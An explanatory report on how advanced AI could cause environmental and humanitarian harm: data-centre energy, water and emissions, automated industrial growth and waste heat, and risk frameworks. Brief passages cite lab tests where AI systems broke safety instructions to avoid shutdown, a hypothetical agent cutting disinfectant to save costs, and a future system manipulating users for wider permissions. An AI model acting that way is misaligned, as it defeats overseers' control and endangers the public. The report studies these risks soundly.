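# How Advanced AI Could Contribute to Environmental and Humanitarian Harm

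## What counts as environmental and humanitarian harm, and how AI could lead to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to environmental and humanitarian harm in several ways. The data centres that run it use electricity, water and minerals. Governments and companies connect it to factories, weapons, power grids and hospitals, where a mistake or an attack has physical effects. Some AI systems also act for long periods with little supervision, and one of them may pursue a goal its owners did not intend. Researchers can already measure some of these harms, but others, including human extinction, exist only as projections from models or as untested scenarios.

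"Advanced AI" means general-purpose systems at least as capable as today's strongest models, including systems that nobody has built yet. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, describes general-purpose systems as able to perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over many steps, using software tools or machines, with little human direction. For example, a system that reads a broken pump's sensors, orders the part, books the repair crew and restarts the pump is working as an agent, while a chatbot that drafts a letter about the pump is not.

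Environmental harm is damage to air, water, soil, the climate or living things, whether or not people suffer from it. A humanitarian disaster is an event that threatens the lives, health or subsistence of many people and exceeds their community's capacity to cope. The condition about coping comes from disaster management. *Disaster*, a glossary entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a disaster as a serious disruption of a community or society that may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources. A disaster can happen suddenly, as when critical infrastructure fails, or build up over years, as drought and sea-level rise do.

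### How the OECD grades severity

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a severity scale for AI. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) bases the scale on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. The examples below use an imaginary AI system that controls the disinfectant in a city's drinking water.

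| Grade | OECD test | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Harm was plausible | The dose drifts a little low, and an operator corrects it before anyone falls ill |
| Serious AI hazard | Death, other serious harm or a disaster was plausible | The dose drops to zero, and an operator notices in time |
| AI incident | Harm occurred | Several households fall ill and recover |
| Serious AI incident | Death or other serious harm occurred | A resident dies |
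| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupted a community and may have tested or exceeded its capacity to cope | Thousands fall ill, the hospitals fill up and the city needs outside help |

Because the definition includes development, a system can cause an incident before anyone uses it. Disruption of infrastructure counts as serious only if it is also irreversible, so a two-week blackout that engineers repair would count only through the deaths or damage it caused. Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can add up to a serious one, so gradual environmental damage could count too. But a reporting scheme built around events will probably catch a poisoned river more easily than a river whose level drops by a few centimetres a year.

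The OECD has since turned the scale into a reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory fields include severity and type of harm, and "environmental" is one of the types. The fields for number of deaths and economic loss are optional.

### Disaster, global catastrophe and extinction

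The highest grade on the OECD scale is "disaster", which would cover both a city without safe water and a war that kills a billion people. Anyone discussing the worst outcomes therefore needs additional terms.

A global catastrophe is severe harm on a worldwide scale. Similarly, Congress in 2022 defined "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. The same law limits "existential risk" to human extinction, but researchers often use the term more broadly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes any outcome from which humanity could never recover its full potential, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, even if billions of people survive. "Extinction" is therefore the safer word when the claim is that everyone dies. For catastrophic risk, the paper suggests a rough threshold of 10% of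 the world's population affected.

A war that killed a billion people would kill at least ten times as many as the influenza pandemic of 1918, whose toll Grey and Segerie put at 50 to 100 million, but it would leave more than seven billion people alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some humans survived. People are widely scattered and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and some could adapt after institutions collapsed. Anyone arguing that a catastrophe would cause extinction therefore has to identify a further mechanism that would reach the survivors. RAND researchers have examined whether nuclear war, disease or extreme warming could do so.

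The difference also shows up in the arithmetic. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of a permanent outcome that follows a catastrophe into two factors. Applied to extinction, the split is:

P(catastrophe and extinction) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Here Q is the probability that humanity avoids extinction, given that the catastrophe happens. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and that humanity would survive 99 out of 100 such events. The chance of extinction by that route is then 0.1%, so quoting the 10% as the chance of extinction would overstate it a hundredfold. The 0.1% is still no reason to think there is little to worry about, because it leaves out the 10% chance of mass death.

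Deaths are only one measure of how bad an event is. RAND, an American research institute, also counts ecosystem instability, societal instability and reduced human capability towards global catastrophic risk. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades incidents where people lose control of an AI system. It uses two criteria, severity and persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun.

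### Misuse, misalignment and structural risk

Grey and Segerie sort the causes of AI risk by where the main responsibility lies, and most discussions use some version of their three categories.

- **Misuse** is harm by people who deliberately use AI for it. Criminals already use AI systems to assist cyberattacks, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
- **Misalignment** is a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users intended. In laboratory tests that the panel cites, AI systems broke their safety instructions in ways that avoided a shutdown.
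- **Structural risk**, which Grey and Segerie call systemic risk, arises from competition or from many interacting decisions, with no single actor intending the result. Imagine that several electricity companies hand their night-time operations to the same AI product and dismiss their night engineers, each because its rivals have done so. One software fault could then black out all their customers, with too few engineers left to restart the grids.

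Sienicki and Sienicki argue that badly specified objectives, harmful users and unsafe incentives can each lead an AI system to behave catastrophically, even if the system itself is not malevolent.

The categories overlap, and writers draw the borders differently. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* defines "misuse" as any catastrophe that stems mainly from human decisions, which includes much of what others would call structural. In one scenario, hackers backed by a rogue state release a virus against an enemy's financial system. It spreads through AI systems embedded in banking, commerce, health care and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. The attack is misuse, but it spreads so far because of a structural weakness: so many sectors depend on connected and similar software. Ordinary malfunctions fit none of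 the three categories well. Stix and colleagues treat them as a separate trigger for loss of control and expect them to happen occasionally even if researchers solve misalignment.

### Threat models

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular cause could lead to a particular harm. "AI could poison a city" is too vague to be one. A useful test, based on Martin's list, is whether the account specifies the mechanisms, the actors, their incentives and the vulnerabilities that the harm depends on.

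The waterworks can serve as a small example. Its managers have told an AI agent to reduce spending on chemicals.

1. The agent finds that less disinfectant means lower spending, and it reduces the dose. *Managers could prevent this by including water safety in the objective, or by denying the agent permission to go below a fixed minimum.*
2. The dosing pump carries out the command. *A mechanical limit on the pump, which no software can change, would stop it.*
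3. Contaminated water flows towards the city. *An independent sensor could raise an alarm, and staff could close the outlet.*
4. Residents drink the water. *A prompt public warning and a supply of bottled water would protect most of them.*
5. Thousands fall ill, and some of the youngest and oldest die. *Clinics with enough staff and supplies would save many of these patients.*

If each of the five safeguards failed one time in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would run to the end once in 100,000 attempts. That figure depends on the failures being independent. If the managers also let the agent set the pump's limit and report the sensor's readings, the first three safeguards could fail together, and the figure would become one in 1,000. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that having a human review every step does not automatically improve outcomes.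 It says people should concentrate on uncertain cases and on decisions that no automatic check can yet verify.

This chain ends in a local disaster. For a global catastrophe, the same failure would have to strike many cities at about the same time, perhaps through shared software, and repair crews would have to fail in most of them. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at every such step, because proving that an agent can choose a dangerous dose does not show whether a city could cope with the result. Blocking one essential step prevents harm by that route only. A vivid scenario is also not a forecast. Martin scores scenarios from 1 to 10 for likelihood and severity but says the scores rest on intuition.

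### From environmental damage to human suffering

Environmental damage usually reaches people more slowly than a bad batch of drinking water, and through several channels at once.

When drought or heat cuts the harvest, food prices rise. Families eat less, then sell the animals and tools they would have needed the following year. Small farmers, who produce about 30% of the world's food according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, are especially vulnerable because they lose food and income together. When wells run dry or pollution spoils a river, households turn to unsafe water. Extreme heat kills directly, through heatstroke and strain on the heart, and shortens the hours people can safely work outdoors. Disease spreads when floods wash sewage into wells or warmer weather lets mosquitoes carry infections into new areas. People who leave a damaged place lose their livelihoods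 and often their access to doctors, and many end up in crowded settlements where infections spread easily.

These channels reinforce one another. *Disaster*, a glossary entry from the Inter-agency Network for Education in Emergencies (INEE), describes climate change as a "risk multiplier" that makes floods, agricultural drought, tropical storms and heat waves more frequent and more intense.

The human toll of an environmental shock depends on people's circumstances as well as the shock's size. In the UNDRR definition, a hazardous event becomes a disaster when it interacts with exposure (who is in the way), vulnerability (how easily it hurts them) and capacity (what they can do about it). When the rains fail, one district may lose a year's profit while another goes hungry because it has no grain store, savings or road to a market. Early aid can reduce the harm. Evidence from 12 countries,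 which the UN panel reviews, suggests that households eat more regularly and sell fewer essential possessions when a forecast triggers aid before the crisis peaks.

An analyst who blames deaths on AI's environmental effects has to show both how much of the environmental damage came from AI and how many of the deaths came from that damage.

### Motivation, ability and opportunity

Suppose the owner of a small firm wonders whether the bookkeeper might steal from it. Theft is much less likely if the bookkeeper isn't inclined to steal, doesn't know how to move money without leaving a trace, or can't make payments without a second signature. The owner has to check each of these separately, by looking at the bookkeeper's references and past conduct, the bookkeeper's skills, and the bank's rules. The remedies also differ, and the owner can require a second signature the same day, even while still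 unsure of the bookkeeper's character.

Analysts also divide questions about AI into motivation, ability and opportunity. An AI system's motivation is the set of goals that best explain its behaviour, which doesn't imply that it has feelings or wishes. The measurable counterpart of motivation is propensity, or how readily the system behaves in a certain way when it has the chance. Ability is what the system can do when it is trying to succeed. Opportunity depends on where people deploy the system and what they connect it to. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system can excel at mathematics or programming and still have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it.

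The distinction between motive and ability applies differently depending on the cause of harm. In misuse, a person has the motive, and the AI system may contribute only the ability. A structural failure or malfunction may involve no harmful motive, so finding no such motive does not rule out harm.

Stix and colleagues start with opportunity because they consider current knowledge of capabilities and propensities too limited to build on. They divide opportunity into the deployment context (the task and its setting), the affordances (the tools and resources the system can use) and the permissions (what it has authority to do with them). People can decide all three now, but Stix and colleagues warn that a highly capable future system could manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more tools and wider permissions.

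## Energy, water and emissions from AI data centres

AI can harm the environment even when it works as its owners intend, because running it takes electricity, water and hardware. Most of this computing happens in data centres, buildings full of computers (servers) and the equipment to power and cool them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says AI's expansion is increasing energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, electronic waste and demand for critical minerals, and that the global South suffers disproportionately. It also warns there is still no standard way to measure and report these effects over AI's whole life cycle. Estimates of electricity use are therefore much better than estimates of the damage from mines, chip factories and scrapyards.

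### From mines to scrapyards

Servers, batteries and AI chips depend on mined materials such as lithium, cobalt, gallium and rare earths. In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University study, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) note that mining uses a lot of energy, water and land and often takes place where environmental protections are weak. Chip factories also use large amounts of electricity and very pure water to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The study's totals for carbon and water cover only the electricity that data centres use, so they leave out mining and chipmaking.

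Next, a developer trains the model by feeding it huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting its internal settings until it performs well. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took about 1.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity over 34 days. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, but independent analysts estimate 50 to 70 GWh over 100 days. Generating that much electricity on an average grid would emit about 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

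Each request to a model also uses electricity, and the amount varies enormously from task to task. Aczel and colleagues attribute 80–90% of AI's energy use to handling these requests.

| Task | Electricity (watt-hours) | Time it would power a 10-watt LED bulb |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether an email is spam | 0.002 | Under a second |
| Answering a typical chatbot prompt | 0.42 | 2.5 minutes |
| Generating an image | 2.9 | 17 minutes |
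| Generating a long, high-resolution video clip | More than 415 | About 42 hours |

Ordinary chat accounts for very little of AI's electricity demand. ChatGPT handles an estimated 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.42 watt-hours each, they would use about 383 GWh a year, less than half a percent of the electricity that Aczel and colleagues attribute to AI as a whole.

Answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (4 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that tracks energy supply and demand. Video generation, reasoning and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. The IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) argues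 that the projected growth in AI's electricity use depends on these newer uses.

Data centre servers eventually become obsolete. Aczel and colleagues warn that AI hardware could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. If this waste isn't recycled properly, its lead, cadmium and mercury can contaminate soil and water, and people who live near the dumps are the most exposed.

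### Electricity use in 2025 and 2030

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. This was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. Aczel and colleagues use a lower figure for 2025, 448 TWh, but almost the same one for 2030.

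Only part of this electricity runs AI. The rest supports video streaming, online shopping and other computing. Aczel and colleagues estimate that AI used about 93 TWh in 2025, just over 20% of the total, and will use 378 TWh in 2030 if its share rises to 40%. The IEA counts all the electricity used by data centres that specialise in AI. It expects their consumption to triple between 2025 and 2030, while Kauf gives a 40% increase for conventional centres. Those growth rates fit the IEA's totals only if AI-focused centres used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030. Depending on the measure, AI used between a fifth and about a third of data-centre electricity in 2025, and is projected to use between 40% and just over half in 2030.

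The totals are also uncertain. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* compares its main projection with three alternatives that make different assumptions about AI uptake, hardware and software efficiency, and bottlenecks in the energy sector. At the top of the range, data centres would use about 4.4% of the world's electricity by 2035, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*.

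A year later, the IEA's main projection for 2030 had risen only slightly, from 945 TWh to 950 TWh. Developers are competing for grid connections, electrical equipment and memory chips, and the IEA thinks these shortages make much faster growth before 2030 less likely. It thinks demand is more likely to exceed the projection after 2030 than before.

### Turning terawatt-hours into tonnes

The emissions from a given amount of electricity depend on how the grid produces it. Each gram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour becomes 1,000 tonnes per TWh, so:

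tonnes of CO₂ = TWh × grams per kilowatt-hour × 1,000

The totals from Aczel and colleagues imply world average emissions of about 422 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Switzerland, with its nuclear and hydroelectric plants, emits 37 grams. India emits about 637 grams, 51% above the average. Suppose all 93 TWh of electricity that AI used in 2025 had come from a grid like one of these.

- **India:** 93 × 637 × 1,000 = about 59 million tonnes
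- **Switzerland:** 93 × 37 × 1,000 = about 3.4 million tonnes

The same computing would have caused 17 times as many emissions on the Indian grid as on the Swiss one. The world emitted about 41.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). AI would have added 0.14% to that total on the Indian grid, about 0.1% on an average grid and 0.008% on the Swiss one.

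Aczel and colleagues estimate that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, will emit 189 million tonnes in 2025, or nearly 0.5% of world emissions. Their estimate for 2030 is 399 million tonnes, but it uses the same 422 grams per kilowatt-hour and so assumes that grids get no cleaner. The IEA expects emissions to double to only about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would be about 2% of emissions from the electricity sector.

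Both estimates could be too low. National averages can mislead because a new data centre may get its power from a plant that would otherwise have closed. In Clover, Virginia, a coal-fired power station will stay open until 2045 as data centres push up demand. Some developers plan to burn natural gas on site rather than wait for a grid connection. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of such projects in the United States, though the IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide to be powering data centres by 2030. Technology companies' own emissions figures are also disputed. Researchers at the University of Cambridge note that some independent reporting suggests much higher emissions.

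Harvard University researchers independently estimated that the 400 largest US data centres emitted more greenhouse gas in a year than Denmark did, according to The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026). The estimate covers a year before the AI boom had really begun.

### Water and local harm

Many data centres evaporate water on site to cool their servers, and the power stations that supply them use far more. Aczel and colleagues estimate that generating electricity for data centres took 4.5 trillion litres of water in 2025 and will take 9.3 trillion in 2030. They compare the 2030 figure with the basic domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa. The comparison gives a sense of the volume, but much of this water evaporates from reservoirs on other continents, so saving it would not give households in Africa more water.

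Cutting carbon can increase water use. The low-carbon Swiss grid in the example above uses more than twice as much water per kilowatt-hour as the world average, because much of its power is hydroelectric. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts carbon by 72% on average but takes more than 30 times the water and 100 times the land.

Global totals are also a poor guide to local shortages, because water use does more harm where water is scarce. In Middenmeer, in the Netherlands, Microsoft's data centres used about 84 million litres of water in 2021, during a severe drought, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. Local farmers, who depend on the same supply, have opposed the complex ever since. Aczel and colleagues give no figure for any crop losses. In Mesa, Arizona, Google has a permit to use up to 5.5 billion litres a year, 65 times what Microsoft used in Middenmeer, though its actual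 use may be lower.

In Querétaro, the centre of Mexico's data-centre industry, the El Centenario reservoir has shrunk, mainly because of a long drought. New data centres compete for the remaining water with communities that already face shortages. Governments in many such places have not kept up with the industry's growth. According to Chatham House's *AI’s environmental footprint is growing in developing and emerging economies* (2026), they urgently need clearer rules on water use, and the effects will be hard to reverse without strong water governance.

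Electricity can run short locally too. Data centres took 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, up from 5% in 2015, and the grid operator stopped approving new ones around Dublin until 2028. In the United States, Kauf finds that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Where these centres burn gas on site, nitrogen oxides from their turbines could reach many of those residents, while most of the people who use the AI live elsewhere.

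### Could AI save more than it emits?

The University of Cambridge reports that some technology leaders, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argue that AI's benefits for the climate will outweigh its environmental harm. AI can tune a factory's machines to waste less energy, or help a grid carry more power through its existing lines. It may also speed up research into cleaner technology, though nobody can reliably quantify the benefits of discoveries that have yet to happen.

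The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules (EJ) of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. By comparison, data centres may use 950 TWh, or about 3.4 EJ, in 2030. If the saved energy were of average carbon intensity, the saving would avoid roughly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about three times what the IEA expects data centres to emit in 2035.

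The 13 EJ is a potential saving that, according to the IEA, depends on companies and governments overcoming the barriers to adoption, but data centres will use electricity even if those barriers remain. Energy companies told the IEA that the biggest barrier is a lack of digital skills.

AI could also make the economy grow faster, which would increase energy use. The IEA estimates that this would raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%, or roughly 4 to 17 EJ measured against the same total as the 3% saving. Subtracting this and the 3.4 EJ for data centres from the 13 EJ saving gives a range from a net saving of about 5 EJ to a net increase of about 8 EJ. The calculation is crude, but it shows that AI could either lower or raise total energy use, depending on how much growth it causes. The agency expects energy policy and energy technology to matter far more than AI-driven growth.

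### The rebound effect

When a resource becomes cheaper to use, people tend to use more of it. The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that disappears for this reason:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose an AI controller is expected to save a steelworks 100 units of energy a year. Its steel becomes cheaper, customers order more, and the steelworks saves only 60 units. The rebound, the share of the expected saving that is lost, is 40%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total energy use rises. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that more efficient use of coal had not reduced England's coal consumption.

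If data centres were the only other energy use to count, AI would still save energy overall even with a fairly large rebound. With 13 EJ of expected savings and 3.4 EJ of data centre consumption, the rebound would have to cancel about 74% of the savings before the net benefit disappeared.

For AI, efficiency gains have so far not stopped electricity use from growing. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If the average task had needed a tenth as much energy as the year before, those centres would have done 15 times as many tasks. In practice, many users also moved on to tasks that need more energy.

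This looks like a rebound of more than 100%, but it is hard to be sure because AI also became more useful during the year and investors put a lot of money into it. Demand would therefore have grown even if efficiency had not improved. Measuring the rebound would require knowing how much AI people would have used at the old cost.

### Why most studies are optimistic

*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, of which 523 dealt with the environment. It classified the findings of 82% of the environmental studies as positive on balance and 8% as negative.

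These studies support the optimists less strongly than they appear to, because most were narrow. About 58% covered a particular application, such as a smart grid, often one that engineers had designed to help the environment. Unsurprisingly, 92% of those were positive, compared with 69% of studies of the computing itself. Only 11% of environmental studies covered system-wide effects such as rebound, and 53% of those were positive.

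A count of studies also ignores the size of the effects. Ten papers about efficient buildings and one about faster economic growth would count as ten to one in AI's favour, even if the growth used up all the energy the buildings saved. Fewer than 5% of the environmental studies covered water. The searches ended in December 2024, before the recent surge in the use of AI agents.

A small majority of even the system-wide studies were positive, so the review does not show that AI is bad for the environment overall. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the review, cites it and argues that the neglected effects could matter far more than the ones researchers usually study. Its most alarming conclusion, that AI could be catastrophic for the environment, depends on explosive economic growth.

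### Could the footprint alone be catastrophic?

On current projections, the footprint of data centres is far too small to cause a global catastrophe by itself. The IEA expects them to emit 350 million tonnes in 2035, less than 1% of what the world emits now. Even if they used 4.4% of the world's electricity that year, the top of the projected range, and grids were no cleaner than today, they would emit less than 2% of the current world total.

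Climate scientists' central estimate is that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Emissions at that 2% level for 25 years would total about 20 billion tonnes and add about a hundredth of a degree. This would still do some harm because it would add to the warming from other emissions, but those other emissions would be overwhelmingly responsible for any climate catastrophe.

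A local humanitarian disaster is easier to imagine, for example if a long drought hit a city that had promised too much of its water to data centres. None of the cases above led to a disaster, and a government could prevent one by supplying households with water first.

*Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) added data centres to World3, the global computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, which warned that unchecked growth could end in collapse. The researchers set the new variables to increase pollution, and the model responded as they expected. The experiment showed that World3 can represent data centres, but it does not measure how likely a collapse is, because its inputs were assumptions.

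Data centres are on course to roughly double their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. If they kept doubling it every five years, by about 2055 they would need as much electricity as the whole world uses today. No IEA projection goes anywhere near that far, and building on that scale would probably require machines that do most of the construction.

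## Automated industry growing faster than the environment can bear

The supply of human workers limits how fast companies can expand production today, even when they can buy more factories. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, factories could produce their own workers, and physical production might grow much faster than ever before. Researchers call this an industrial explosion. It could damage the environment even if every machine worked as its owner intended, because doubling production without changing methods also doubles the mining, pollution and heat. Nobody has observed an industrial explosion, so the evidence consists of calculations and scenarios.

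### Three stages of growth

Davidson and Hadshar's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as rough, divides the growth of automated industry into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology.

At first, AI systems plan while people do the physical work. A builder might wear a camera and an earpiece so that an AI system can watch the job and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that twice as many people might do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. They round the combined effect to a tenfold rise in output. This gain comes only once, because people can only work so fast.

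Robots then replace the human workers. Together, factories can reproduce the whole system, with one making motors and another making the machines that make motors, so no single robot has to copy itself. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with plentiful AI and today's physical technology, it would double in about a year.

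The doubling time for the number of robots would then shrink as manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three doublings, the first three would last a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. After five and a quarter years, the world would have 512 times as many robots.

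Nanotechnology would use machines too small to see, which could in principle copy themselves faster still. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit fly populations can double in days. But nobody yet knows how to make tiny machines that could build industrial infrastructure such as a power station. This stage is by far the most speculative, and the environmental argument does not depend on it.

### How fast robot factories could multiply

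In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses economic data to estimate the speed of the robot-factory stage. Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost.

The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, shows how much electricity, ore and machining the smelters need. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Binder took the tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and replaced the human labour with robots and computer chips. He then calculated which mix of industries could reproduce itself fastest, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. In that mix every industry grows at the same yearly rate, g, and:

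doubling time in years = 0.693 ÷ g

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (Binder, 2026), an earlier and more technical post, gives g as 0.56 if factories keep their present working hours, so that output would double in about 15 months. If factories run day and night, g is 0.79 and output would double in about 10.5 months.

The economy grows much more slowly now because it reinvests so little. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them, but robots would remove that obstacle. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks.

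Binder makes one bold assumption, that AI can do all the work the machine economy needs, and several cautious ones. He assumes no other new technology and keeps 2017 production methods, although engineers designed them around human workers. The yearly doubling also requires owners to reinvest almost everything. If they reinvested half, output would double every 20 months.

### Why the first doubling would take several years

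The United States could not start growing at this rate immediately, because it makes too little of what a machine economy needs. It has plenty of restaurants, shops and houses, but few factories that make machine tools or raw metal. Those industries would have to expand before they could equip all the other industries.

Binder modelled this transition while holding people's consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take longest to double, since power stations need a lot of equipment and the sector is already large. Binder uses utilities as a rough measure of the whole economy's size.

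| Utilities output compared with today | Present working hours | Running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume that new factories start operating immediately. Allowing for construction time and some growth in consumption, Binder estimates that the first doubling would take four to five years, even with equipment running day and night. The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. In a simpler version of the model, spending 13% of national income on the automated sector doubles total output in about five years, while spending 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

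Governments would therefore have a few years to see the growth coming and respond. But they would have less time to respond to each later doubling, and each would add as much production as all the earlier growth combined.

### Carbon dioxide would do damage first

Suppose the world economy grew eightfold while industry kept burning fuel as it does now. Emissions would rise from 41.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to about 333 billion. At 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, this would warm the planet by 0.15°C every year, or 1°C in less than seven years.

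Fuel shortages would not prevent this. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, but coal and natural gas would last much longer. An economy could switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead, but at today's costs it would then double roughly every two years rather than every year.

That is still very fast, but it might not be fast enough for a country with rivals. Suppose two equal countries have finished the transition, and one burns coal and doubles its output every year while the other runs on clean power and doubles its output every two years. After four years, the first would produce 16 times its original output and the second four times. A government that feared its neighbour's army would therefore be under pressure to use coal.

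Fast growth could also produce a lot of waste. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, lists cheaper, shorter-lived buildings and equipment among the changes that would speed up growth. A short-lived factory makes economic sense if it can pay for itself many times over before it wears out, but replacing it means mining more materials and disposing of the old one.

### The waste-heat sum

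Clean power would cut the carbon dioxide, but it would leave another problem. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whether it passes through a motor, a furnace or a computer chip. This waste heat is harmless on a global scale today. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), and the Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres:

20 trillion watts ÷ 510 trillion square metres = about 0.04 watts per square metre

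*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares this with the extra warming from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air, which is nearly 70 times as strong at 2.7 watts per square metre.

If energy use rose a hundredfold, waste heat would reach 4 watts per square metre, about the same as the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. On Binder's figures for present working hours, energy output would be eight times today's level after 7.7 years and would then double about every 1.3 years. If the whole world followed that path and nothing slowed it, energy use would reach a hundred times today's level 12 or 13 years after full automation.

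Balbi and Lingam also give a simple formula for the temperature. With their values for the Earth, it becomes:

warming in °C = 288 × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^¼ − 1]

Q is the waste heat and 238 is the sunlight Earth absorbs, both in watts per square metre, and 288 is Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin.

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
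|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.1°C |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 4 | 1.2°C |
| 500 times | 9 | 20 | 5.9°C |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 40 | 11.4°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12°C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and many other mammals. Warming would only have to about double to go from the first level to the second.

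The formula probably underestimates the eventual warming, because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Climate scientists' best estimate is that doubled carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. But the oceans would take decades to warm fully. Waste heat also stops as soon as people switch the machines off, whereas carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries.

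Growth on this scale would also go far beyond what people need for a comfortable life. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also rose tenfold, the waste heat would cause about a tenth of a degree of warming. Waste heat would become dangerous only if countries or companies kept building long after reaching that level of output.

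### Why solar power changes the sum

Coal, gas and nuclear plants release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Much of the sunlight that solar panels use would have heated the ground anyway, so the panels add heat only to the extent that they absorb light the ground would have reflected.

Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on a patch of pale desert, which reflects 30 and absorbs 70. A dark solar panel on the same spot reflects 10 and absorbs 90. It turns 20 of those 90 into electricity, which becomes heat when somebody uses it. The panel therefore adds 20 units of heat while supplying 20 units of electricity. A nuclear plant would release about 60 units of heat to supply the same electricity, because it loses about two-thirds of its energy as waste heat. On dark ground that already reflected only 10 units, the panel would add no heat.

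Balbi and Lingam find that an ideal solar panel, which reflects nothing and turns all the light into electricity, adds only about 30% as much heat as the power it supplies. Real panels are much less efficient, so their location matters a great deal.

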